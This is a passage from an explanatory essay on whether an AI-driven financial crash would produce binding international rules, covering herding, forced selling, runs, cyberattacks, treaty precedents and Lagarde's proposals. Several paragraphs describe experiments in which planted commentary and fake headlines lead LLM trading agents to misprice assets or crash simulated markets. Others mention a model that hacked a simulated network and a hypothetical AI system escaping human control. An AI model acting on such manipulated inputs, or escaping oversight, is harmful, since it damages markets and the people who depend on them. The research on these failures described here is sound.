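# Would an AI-Driven Financial Crash or Job Shock Produce Binding International Rules?

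## The shocks in question and what makes an international rule binding

An AI-driven shock is a sudden, large economic loss that AI systems, attacks using them, or investment in them started or made much worse. It might be a market crash or the loss of a great many jobs within months. Banks, stock exchanges and AI companies do business across borders, so governments would have to decide what, if anything, to do together. There are three competing predictions. The first is that the damage would drive governments to adopt binding international rules, meaning that a state that did not comply would breach international law. The second is that financial regulators would agree on common standards that nobody has a legal duty to follow. The third is that each country would repair its own markets and support its own workers, with little agreement between countries.

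*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that an AI crisis could bring rapid and binding international change if governments prepare for it. Whether it would depends largely on the kind of crisis and on what "binding" means.

### Four kinds of shock

AI trading systems could drive a crash without any person deciding to sell. Many banks and funds let software decide when to buy and sell, and firms whose programs rely on similar models or data may all sell at the same moment, which economists call herding. Each sale pushes the price down, and the lower price triggers more programs to sell. Automated trading helped deepen the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

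A failure or cyberattack could also hit many financial firms at once. The weak point may be a critical third party, an outside supplier such as a cloud or AI company whose failure would disrupt many firms. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a simultaneous failure across the major AI providers that brings down the systems depending on them, from banking to food distribution. AI is involved in these cases too, either as the product that breaks or as an attacker's tool, although a person may have picked the target of an attack. A cloud outage in which AI played no part would fall outside the definition.

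In a collapse in the value of AI companies, investors who bet on AI by paying high prices for shares lose faith and sell, though every model may be working as its makers intended. Something similar happened in late 2026, when shares fell sharply after news that did not concern a malfunction. On 20 November the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 3.7% and ended more than 10% below its 6 October peak, as Troise and Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*. The main Japanese and South Korean indices each lost more than 5%. Troise and Veiga attributed the slide partly to doubts about AI companies' valuations and heavy spending, and partly to midterm elections in which candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction had won. Shares fell sharply again on 4 December after reports that the chipmaker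 Nvidia would probably delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

A fall in share prices hurts shareholders first, but lenders can also lose money if the companies have borrowed. The Bank of England estimated in November that hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centres, would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts that at about 8% of all bond borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. If AI revenue falls short of expectations, the holders of those bonds share the losses.

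A sudden loss of jobs lies somewhere in between. AI contributes directly by doing work people used to do, but employers decide on the layoffs, and some may cut staff as a bet on what AI will do next year. The losses would amount to a labor shock only if jobs disappeared too fast for normal hiring and retraining to absorb. The Straits Times reported that the American economy unexpectedly lost jobs in November 2026, but that the unemployment rate fell to 4%. That is far from a labor shock, whatever part AI had in the losses.

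Job losses and a share collapse may have opposite causes. Mass layoffs are most likely if AI works very well, while valuations are most likely to collapse if it does not, or if its profits are too small and come too late. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, said in November that its staff were modeling a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that lowers share prices.

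The useful scope of a rule also depends on whether the shock comes from AI's actions or from people's bets on AI. After a trading crash or a supplier's failure, regulators might require tests of models, limits on automated selling or backup suppliers. After a collapse in valuations, they would more naturally target borrowing and disclosure, and they could write those rules without knowing how a language model works. The Bank of England warned of both kinds of danger in July 2026, citing market exuberance about AI and cyber threats, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026). A real crisis could combine the two if, for example, a cyberattack set off a market panic that burst an already weak bubble.

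### The bodies that would respond

For the financial shocks, at least, governments could turn to existing institutions. The G20 is a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, whose leaders and finance ministers set common priorities for the world economy. Its members account for 85% of world output, according to *The G20*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry. It has no charter, founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and it decides by consensus, so it can commission reforms but cannot order them.

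The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) found that members consider the G20 most effective in a crisis but think its effectiveness has declined. A majority mentioned geopolitical tension, an overgrown agenda and poor continuity from year to year. The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, boycotted the previous summit in Johannesburg and then set a narrow agenda for its own (Sidiropoulos, *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, 2025).

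The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009, brings together senior officials from the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the G20 countries and a few other financial centers, such as Singapore and Switzerland. They look for risks to the financial system, agree on minimum standards and review one another's progress. American and Chinese authorities both belong. The FSB reports to the G20 but says it forms its policy views independently.

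Two more specialized bodies write much of the detail. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) sets standards for banks, including how much capital they should hold against losses. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors, according to *International organizations* by the Polish financial regulator, KNF. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) sets standards for stock and derivatives markets. Its main members are the national agencies that regulate those markets, and it too depends on them to put its standards into practice.

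### From domestic fixes to treaties

The possible responses form a ladder, which runs from action by one country alone to treaties that other states can enforce.

1. A domestic fix is a rule that one country, or the EU for its members, adopts for its own markets or workers. The Dodd-Frank Act, with which the US Congress tightened oversight of American finance after the 2008 crisis, is a large example.

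2. With shared information, each country keeps its own rules and its regulators help one another to enforce them. IOSCO admits a national securities commission as an ordinary member only if it has signed a memorandum on exchanging information. Signatories made 56 exchanges under it in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*.

3. Soft law consists of agreed international standards or principles that create no legal duty until a country writes them into its own law. In late 2026 the FSB completed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI.

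4. Soft law copied into national law keeps its informal international status but acquires legal force at home. Basel III, the set of bank standards that the Basel Committee drew up after 2008, took this route. Wilkinson and colleagues list the United States, China, the EU, the UK, Japan and India among the jurisdictions that follow it.

5. A treaty places the legal duty on the state itself. The Hague Securities Convention settles which country's law governs shares and bonds that investors hold through a bank or broker. It took effect in 2017 with three parties: the United States, Switzerland and Mauritius.

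6. A treaty with inspection or penalties adds a way to check on states or make them pay for a breach. The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade without the Fund's approval. IMF staff examine members' economic policies, normally every year, and a member in breach can lose access to the Fund's loans and eventually its vote.

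Financial treaties exist, but no worldwide treaty sets how much capital a bank must hold or rules for how a trading program may behave. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a disaster that did produce treaties, the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

### Legal form and practical effect

The ladder ranks responses by their legal form, and a response on a lower rung can have a larger effect than one above it. The Basel standards are an example. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) has no authority over states, and its decisions have no legal force. Members nonetheless commit to apply its standards at home by a set date and to undergo reviews of how consistently they do so. Each country adopts the standards through its ordinary rule-making, after which a bank that ignores them breaks national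 law and answers to its own supervisor. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), a law article about soft law turning into hard law, notes that the Committee encouraged members to use whatever authority they had to enact and enforce its guidelines.

Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have scored banks on their importance to the world financial system. Any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces heavier supervision and must meet planning requirements and hold extra capital. These consequences apply even though the scheme began as an agreement without legal force.

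A treaty, on the other hand, may require little. The Hague convention creates a real legal duty for the states that joined, but the duty is narrow and doesn't require banks to hold more capital. Negotiators may accept a binding text because it requires so little. Wilkinson and colleagues see that danger in UN talks on AI, where the need for consensus weakens the content to what every state will accept. The FSB and the Basel Committee also decide by consensus, so soft law can be diluted too. But soft law has a practical advantage, which the FSB notes in describing its own membership, in that the officials who agree on a policy also have the authority to carry it out.

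Legal form matters most when a government changes its mind. Suppose a country has copied a Basel capital standard into its law and later cuts the requirement by half. Its banks follow the new law. Other members can object and publish a critical review, but they cannot claim that the country has broken international law, as they could if it had made the same promise in a treaty. The FSB's governing documents preserve this freedom. Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) states that the charter is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. Under the articles of association that the FSB (2013) adopted about seven months later, members can recuse themselves at any time from decisions that do not fit their own laws or policies. A government can therefore abandon a soft standard whenever it wants, but to abandon a treaty commitment it must breach the treaty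 or formally withdraw, although without inspection the other parties may be slow to notice a breach.

A forecast of "binding rules" can mean that states would take on a legal duty, or only that banks would face requirements they could not avoid. The precedents that Wilkinson and colleagues cite, the FSB and Basel III, are good evidence that a crisis can change what banks must do, but much weaker evidence that it would lead to a treaty, since neither binds states under international law.

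### Rules for banks and rules for AI developers

An agreement on how banks use AI would be a different outcome from an agreement on how companies develop it. The FSB's 12 practices concern use, since they address financial institutions that adopt AI. A stricter version might require a bank to test a trading model before using it, or to keep a second supplier in reserve. An AI company could meet every request from its banking customers and still train whatever frontier models it liked, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. An agreement on development would apply to that training, for instance by obliging governments to limit certain kinds of it or to admit foreign inspectors to AI laboratories.

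The negotiators would also differ. Finance ministries, central banks and market regulators hold the national seats at the FSB, and most of them have no power over how a company trains a model. They could make a far-reaching agreement on AI in banking that didn't cover AI development, even if a developer's system had caused the crash.

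## How AI could start or deepen a financial crash

A fall in prices becomes a crash when it makes other investors sell, or when it leaves banks and funds unable to pay what they owe. AI could start the fall, for example if trading programs act on a false news story or attackers use AI to break into banks. It could also deepen the fall by making more firms sell at once and leaving people less time to step in. In nearly every case, the damage also depends on older weaknesses, above all debt.

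### Herding

Banks that build their trading systems separately may still make the same trades at the same time, because they often buy the same market data and their language models may have been trained on much the same text.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested how similarly language models trade. The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, and analysts' opinions. Because any competent trader buys underpriced assets, they subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap explained. What remained matched more closely in pairs of more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

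Shared habits matter because they do not cancel out. If a thousand traders have unrelated quirks, some buy while others sell and the price barely moves. Ross and colleagues calculated that pooling any number of these models would remove only about half of the variance in their unexplained trades. The link to capability is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because seven models give only 21 pairs and those pairs overlap, with each model appearing in six.

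AI traders that act alike can also make prices more accurate. The same team simulated trading in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were language models with an estimate of that value, and the rest bought and sold at random. The larger the share of AI traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling the trader to use a lower figure. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market of only random traders. One of the three models traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

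Real markets are unlikely to behave that badly, since the comments amounted to an instruction and every AI trader read the same ones. But an attacker might well try to spread a single false story. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three newer models a fake headline, and each sold its whole position. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 AI agents that decided as these models did, the headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and the orders arrived at almost the same time.

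A crash could also deepen without an attacker. When Wang and Saxena used 400 agents whose model sells as prices fall, a 9.2% drop, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, grew to 17.3%. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks never started in their 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model removed both effects, so much of the danger came from how people design the agents. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Banks may be more careful than academics, but ordinary investors use such agents too. The American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

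*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, cites contrary results from experiments at the Federal Reserve, in which the agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. The two sets of results may be compatible. An AI trader with its own information may be less likely than a person to copy others, but many AI traders with the same information can make the same trades without copying each other. Nobody knows which situation is closer to real trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, treats an AI flash crash as plausible but notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents jointly affect a market.

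### Forced selling by indebted investors

An investor with debts may have to sell even if it expects prices to recover. Suppose ten funds each hold assets worth 100 and owe 80, and their lenders insist on this ratio. Each fund then has 20 of its own money invested. If bad news lowers prices by 2%, each fund's assets are worth 98, it still owes 80, and its own money falls to 18. At the same ratio, 18 can support assets of only 90, so each fund sells 8 and uses the proceeds to repay debt.

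If each unit sold lowers prices by 0.02%, the ten funds' combined sale of 80 units lowers prices by a further 1.6%. Each fund must then sell nearly 6 more units, which lowers prices by about another 1.2%. Each round of selling is smaller than the last, and prices settle after falling nearly 7% in total. The funds lose about 29% of their own money, compared with the 10% they would have lost from the original bad news alone.

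Prices fall much less if only two of the funds follow the rule and the other eight keep their holdings, perhaps because their lenders are patient. The first forced sale then lowers prices by 0.32%, and the total fall is about 2.4%.

AI could push a market from the mild case towards the severe one. Funds with similar risk models tend to reach their limits together. Speed also matters because buyers need time to raise money and check that an asset is cheap. If faster selling meant that each unit sold lowered prices by 0.025% instead of 0.02%, the total fall with ten funds would be just over 10%. But none of this requires AI, since a spreadsheet could apply the selling rule. Without debt, there would be no forced sales.

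Real markets carry plenty of debt. In one popular trade, hedge funds borrow to buy US government bonds and at the same time sell futures, contracts to deliver such bonds later, to profit from a small difference in price. The IMF put this trade at roughly $1 trillion in April 2026. The funds rely on short-term loans, so they might have to sell many bonds quickly if lenders pulled back. Shares carry a similar risk. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) judges prices of risky assets to be stretched and warns that a sudden correction could force investors to reduce their borrowing. Hedge funds can sell shares quickly. In November 2026, they took five trading days to undo all their net purchases of AI shares since the start of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*.

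### Runs in which fast systems anticipate one another

In a run, investors sell or withdraw money because they expect others to do so, even if no lender forces them to. The first to leave get a good price and the last may get nothing, so investors have a reason to move early.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI would make the move from calm to crisis more abrupt. They use a mathematical model in which each investor chooses to run or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run reaches the financial system's resilience, θ. Running brings neither gain nor loss. Staying costs c and brings in a larger amount, b, but only if there is no crisis. In the simplest version, investors cause a crisis whenever θ is below c/b. If staying costs 1 and can bring in 2, that threshold is one half.

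Nobody can observe the financial system's resilience exactly. When investors have only rough information, some underestimate it and leave early while others stay too long, so withdrawals build up gradually as conditions get worse. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI gives investors more precise information. The danger point stays the same, but investors now agree on whether resilience is above or below it. Hardly anyone withdraws until resilience falls just below that point, and then nearly everyone does. A regulator who watched withdrawals for signs of trouble would therefore get little warning.

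Separately, if investors put enough weight on information they all share, the same system can survive or collapse depending on what they expect one another to do. A small piece of coordinated misinformation could then start a self-fulfilling run.

Speed moves the danger point itself. Suppose that a person who tries to run gets out in time with probability p, while an AI system always succeeds. If AI systems make up a share μ of all investors, the danger point becomes:

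θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If c/b is one half and p is 0.6, the danger point is 0.3 when all investors are human. It rises to 0.4 when half are AI systems, so a financial system with a resilience of 0.35 goes from safe to unsafe with no other change. People also have more reason to leave early when they know faster investors may get out first.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and extreme events worse, and that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. However, they do not fit the model to market data, and two parts of their argument are in tension. The sudden switch depends on AI having better information than people, yet they also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because every crisis differs from those in its training data. An AI system that misreads a new kind of crisis might run too early or too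 late. If most systems misread it in the same way, the switch would still be abrupt, but because of their shared errors rather than precise information.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, each played by a language model, who decided over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money. The depositors could not talk to one another, and they saw the bank's public accounts one round late. The bank could survive if they stayed, but once its cash ran out, it had to sell assets at a discount to pay those who withdrew. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of runs, and with four of the models it failed every time. In a similar test, eight creditors decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, who defaulted in 83% of runs.

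The researchers set up both situations so that either outcome was possible, and all the depositors in a simulation were copies of one model. The failure rates therefore don't tell us how often real banks would fail, or whether people would have been calmer. They do show that cautious decisions by AI agents can cause a bank run even if nobody instructs the agents to cause harm. Letting depositors form coalitions that restricted their members' withdrawals helped a great deal, and the bank then failed in only 26% of simulations.

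### Cyberattacks on many firms at once

Banks share operating systems, cloud services and payment networks. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in one of these could break into many banks before any of them had fixed it. Payments would stop, and firms expecting money would have to borrow or sell assets to pay their own bills. Customers who could not see their balances might try to move their money elsewhere. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) describes much the same sequence, from payment disruption and a shortage of cash to fire sales, in which firms sell assets quickly at low prices.

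The evidence for the first step in that sequence is fairly strong. Attackers were already getting faster in 2025, when they took an average of 29 minutes to spread from one part of a victim's network to another, 65% less than in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure from the security company CrowdStrike. It also describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In internal tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help.

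IMF head Kristalina Georgieva told journalists in Brussels in June 2026 that in the wrong hands the abilities of advanced AI models "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos...*. She added that there is no world cybersecurity organization and that one is hard to imagine given the state of geopolitics. Digital Watch's *IMF chief calls for stronger cooperation on AI-related cybersecurity risks* reports that she also called in the speech for advanced and developing economies to work together. Georgieva was describing what an attacker might be able to do, and neither article estimates how likely such an attack is.

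Evidence for the later steps is thinner, because no AI-assisted attack has yet stopped payments at many large banks at once. In May the IMF said that the most advanced hacking abilities were not yet widely available and that specialized financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, though it expected both protections to weaken. Banks can also use AI to spot intruders and find flaws before attackers do. But after a meeting in June, the FSB (2026) warned that rushed or badly executed software fixes may add to the problems.

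### Failure of a shared supplier

Even without an attack, a faulty update or a power cut at a data center might take a critical third party's AI service offline for hundreds of banks. The harm would depend on what the banks use it for. If staff use it to summarize documents, the outage delays their work by a few hours. If it screens payments for fraud, banks must either let payments through unchecked or hold them back. If it helps to set prices, dealers may stop trading until it returns. Sellers would then find few buyers, just when firms with delayed payments needed cash.

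Adrian and colleagues cite two payment system outages, at the Bank of England in 2023 and in the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025, as evidence that a technical fault can disrupt core financial markets. Neither grew into a financial crisis. An outage that lasted for days or came during a market panic could be worse, but supervisors would struggle to estimate by how much. Adrian and colleagues note that monitoring of these dependencies is still at an early stage, with few standard measures and uneven coverage between countries.

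An AI supplier can also fail by staying online but giving poor answers, which ordinary software suppliers rarely do. If an update makes a popular model underestimate the risk of some type of loan, the lenders that use it may all lend too much for months before anyone notices. A second supplier would protect a bank against an outage, but perhaps not against this kind of error. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies behave in many of the same ways.

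### The financing loop

A collapse in AI valuations could spread quickly because AI companies, chip makers and cloud firms invest in and buy from one another. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power, and Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic.

A simple example shows why that can be fragile. A chip maker invests 10 in an AI company that earns 4 from its own customers. The AI company pays all 14 to a cloud firm for computing, and the cloud firm spends half of that, 7, on chips. The chip maker reports healthy sales and its share price rises, which makes it easier to invest again. If the chip maker then loses confidence and stops investing, the AI company can pay for only 4 of computing. The cloud firm's revenue from the AI company falls by more than two-thirds, and chip orders fall from 7 to 2, even though the AI company's customers are paying as much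 as before.

Sales within the loop are weaker evidence of demand than sales to outsiders, although such deals are not improper and the chips and data centers are real. When one company cuts its spending, another quickly loses sales. Lenders would also lose money if cloud firms had borrowed to build data centers they could no longer fill. The Next Web puts the large technology companies' AI-related capital commitments for 2026 at more than $700 billion. In the same Brussels speech, Georgieva listed an AI bust among the "low probability, very high impact" risks.

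### Old weaknesses and steadying effects

A sceptic could fairly reply that debt and panic caused crashes long before AI. Danielsson and Uthemann trace crises as far back as 1763 to the same three weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and a system that nobody can see clearly. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) note in *Intelligent financial system* that simple rule-based programs were already herding in the American stock market crash of 1987. Bank runs can also happen quickly without AI. In March 2023, people and companies asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day.

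AI may also steady markets. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) lists better risk management, easier trading and closer monitoring among AI's possible benefits, and says existing regulation covers many of the risks. The simulations by Ross and colleagues partly support the view that AI can steady markets, since AI traders with accurate information kept prices closer to true value.

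The sceptic is right that AI alone would rarely cause a crash. In the example of the ten funds, the fall would have stopped at 2% if none of them had been in debt. But the benefits can add to the dangers, because a market that is calm on most days encourages investors to borrow more. Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that AI may set the safety deposits on risky trades too low and so encourage people to make more of them. Several quiet years could leave the system with more debt when a shock came.

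### Which channels would leave proof

Governments would be more likely to blame AI for a crash, and to write rules about it, if investigators could show that it was the cause. An outage at an AI supplier would leave the clearest proof, because the supplier's records would show when the service stopped and hundreds of customers would have logged the same fault at the same minute. Poor answers from a model that stayed online would be harder to trace, but investigators could at least compare the old and new versions on the same cases.

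After a cyberattack, investigators could usually establish that somebody had broken in, but they might not be able to show that the attack succeeded because of AI. Adrian and colleagues report that the vast majority of recently detected attacks used no malicious software and moved through authorized routes, which leaves little evidence to examine. If the attacker had used a company's online model, the company might have a record of the requests, but there would be no such record if the attacker had run a downloaded model on a private computer.

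A collapse of the financing loop would obviously involve the AI industry and its investors, but it would not stem from anything an AI system had done. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after American voters backed limits on data centers. No one needed to inspect a model to explain that fall. Investigators could document forced selling just as easily from loan agreements and trading records, which would mostly point to debt as the cause.

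Herding and runs would be the hardest to prove. Exchanges record who sold and when, but not why. To show that similar models were responsible, investigators would need to know which model each firm used, what information it received, and how much freedom it had to trade. Those records would be spread across many firms and several countries. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had recorded coordination between firms' agents in a live market, so investigators would have no normal level of coordination to compare with. They would also have to show that human traders with the same news and debts would not have sold.

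## The case that a crash would bring binding international rules

Wilkinson and colleagues make the fullest case that a crisis could lead to binding rules. They argue that governments cannot reach a binding agreement on AI now, but that a crisis could briefly make one possible, especially an economic crisis that hurt every major power. They do not forecast a treaty. Whether governments sign anything after a crash may depend on whether they agree about its cause, which Wilkinson and colleagues think helped the response to the 2008 crisis succeed.

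### Why governments cannot agree now

The United States and China could each block a worldwide agreement, and Wilkinson and colleagues think both have reasons to. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so Washington can regulate them at home and gains little by promising other countries that it will. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model. But without inspections, neither country could be sure the other was keeping its promises. In September 2026 Beijing called appeals to slow AI down alarmist, and President Trump spoke of a conspiracy against the technology, according to LaPresse's *AI, l'Onu avverte* (2026).

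Other governments apply less pressure than one might expect. Countries such as Britain are reluctant to regulate strictly because they want investment from American technology companies and access to their models. The EU has a binding law on AI, but many governments that might have copied it have looked to other approaches.

Regulators are also short of money and information. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major AI companies spend in a week. Officials often have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them, so governments disagree about what AI systems can do as well as about how to regulate them. Better summits would not solve these problems, because each government pursues what it sees as its own interest. A crisis might change that by making it more damaging for governments to do nothing.

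### How a disaster can weaken a veto

This argument draws on the theory of focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that put a neglected problem on the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, whose work Wilkinson and colleagues cite, developed the theory by studying oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. In his account, the public and policymakers learn of such an event at almost the same time, so the industry concerned has no time to keep the problem quiet. The event also draws attention to groups that were already asking for new rules.

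For example, the US Congress had argued since the 1970s over who should pay for oil spills. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

Some disasters change very little. Birkland found that hurricanes did much less than earthquakes to advance policy on preventing damage, partly because hurricanes lacked a comparable community of experts pressing for it. An industry can also limit the consequences by blaming one careless operator. After an AI-driven crash, banks might blame a single reckless fund, and an AI company might say its customer had misused the model. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the opportunity for change is short, since attention moves on, old interests regroup, or another crisis begins.

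Birkland's cases were mostly about American domestic politics, where a majority in Congress can pass a law over the oil industry's objections. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a crash would produce a worldwide treaty only if it changed the minds of the American and Chinese governments.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that leaders whose own banks are failing may decide they are better off cooperating than not. They also suggest that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and lets a few officials bypass people who could normally block them. Being able to act quickly and bypass opponents helps more with a rescue than with a treaty. A finance minister can guarantee bank deposits overnight, but most treaties need approval at home after negotiations end, by which time the emergency may be over.

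### The four conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues draw their conditions from three crises: the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the WannaCry cyberattack, in which malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. They consider the international response to the financial crisis the most successful of the three, and attribute its success to four conditions.

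1. Shared harm: banks failed and lending froze in all the major economies at once, so each government had something to gain from cooperation.

2. Existing institutions: central banks, finance ministries and the G20 could act without first having to create a new organization.

3. Agreed causes: officials understood how losses spread from one bank to another and described the problem in the same terms.

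4. Concentrated authority: emergency powers allowed a small number of officials to make decisions quickly.

The paper concludes that economic and infrastructure crises that hit all major powers alike "offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance". An accident with an autonomous weapon would probably make one country the victim and another the culprit, but in a banking crisis, rival governments may still need the same payment systems to keep working. Most politicians also accept the authority of financial experts.

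The condition that countries agree on the cause would be far easier to meet after a long outage at an AI supplier than after a crash caused by herding, which would be much harder to trace. In either case, American and Chinese losses might be very unequal.

The paper is not entirely consistent about which crises help most. After discussing WannaCry, it says that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption, because experts can settle matters without their political leaders. By that reasoning, a supplier's failure would be easier to coordinate on than a general market collapse, but the failure might be too small to make a president reconsider a treaty.

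### Treaties drafted in advance

Because the opportunity would be short, Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to draft treaties before a crisis. They recommend outlining the main duties and enforcement arrangements in advance and writing the rest as separate parts, so that negotiators can choose the ones that fit the crisis. A draft might, for example, require every state to warn others when an AI failure within its borders threatened banks abroad, with optional chapters on automated trading, shared suppliers and cyberattacks. They also advise states to use existing bodies to monitor compliance where possible.

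Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which commits countries to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a draft years before enough other countries were willing to accept it, so delegates had a text to work from once the politics changed. They had also met informally, which let them try out ideas without committing their governments.

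The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can still be useful years later, but it is weak evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster led countries to agree. It also amended the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that nearly every country had already joined and that had its own fund to help poorer members comply, whereas AI has no such treaty to amend.

Finance has a binding treaty, the one that founded the IMF, but amending it requires approval from three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The United States holds more than 15%, so it could block any amendment by itself.

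Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states could agree on a draft early and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until they decide whether to bring it into force. That makes drafting easier, but it postpones the questions on which the United States and China are now stuck. Officials with a draft would not have to invent wording during a panic, though they would still have to persuade both governments to accept inspections.

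Allied countries have begun some preparation. Santucci (2026), in *Stress test, così il G7 mette alla prova l'AI*, reports that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wants to simulate AI attacks on its members' economic systems to find out how ready they are. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend such exercises. But China is not in the G7, so officials would not be practicing with the country whose agreement would be hardest to get.

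### What Christine Lagarde asked for

Christine Lagarde is the most prominent official to call for international rules on AI because of financial danger. She is president of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks. At a symposium in Venice on work in the age of AI, on 17 June 2026, she said that financial crises had destroyed more jobs and wealth in recent history than technology ever had, and that the ECB could best serve Europeans by making sure AI did not lead to one, Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB* reported.

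She said that when share prices and private debt rise sharply together, a financial crisis follows within two years about one time in seven. Il Sole 24 Ore quotes her as adding that growth in private debt was contained and that she did not see such a crisis emerging.

Lagarde's firmest requests concerned Europe. She wanted banks to invest seriously in their defenses, and she called for careful oversight and a European capital markets union, which would make it easier for savings in one EU country to finance companies in another. The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) reports that she also called for global AI governance modeled on the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. That description is the reporter's, and the quotations from the speech do not mention a treaty, what states would have to give up, or who would inspect them.

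Those details matter because the nuclear bargain was unequal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while five countries may keep theirs as long as they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. An exact copy for AI might let the United States and China keep their frontier models while Europe promised not to build any. Lagarde probably did not want that. In the same speech she complained of Europe's "profound vulnerability" after its access to the most advanced models stopped for 90 minutes, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*. She may have meant only that rivals can sometimes agree to limit a danger they share.

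The Next Web also reports that the ECB had tested 109 banks against an "AI-powered" cyberattack. This was probably the test that the ECB (2024) finished in July 2024, which covered the same number of banks and checked 28 of them more extensively. According to The Paypers, the ECB asked banks to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. The test measured how well banks could recover, so it is poor evidence that they could keep out an attacker who used AI.

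The ECB soon ordered euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October for defending themselves against AI-enabled attacks, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*. EU law already gives the ECB power over those banks, so it did not need any other country to agree.

In November Lagarde said she hoped that the United States and China would both join an international framework and that it would exist before an incident occurred, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce* reported. Her example was an AI system for air traffic control that escaped human control after someone tampered with it. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to international rules until after a disaster, although they call their own approach "second-best".

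### From the crash of 1929 to the treaty of 1944

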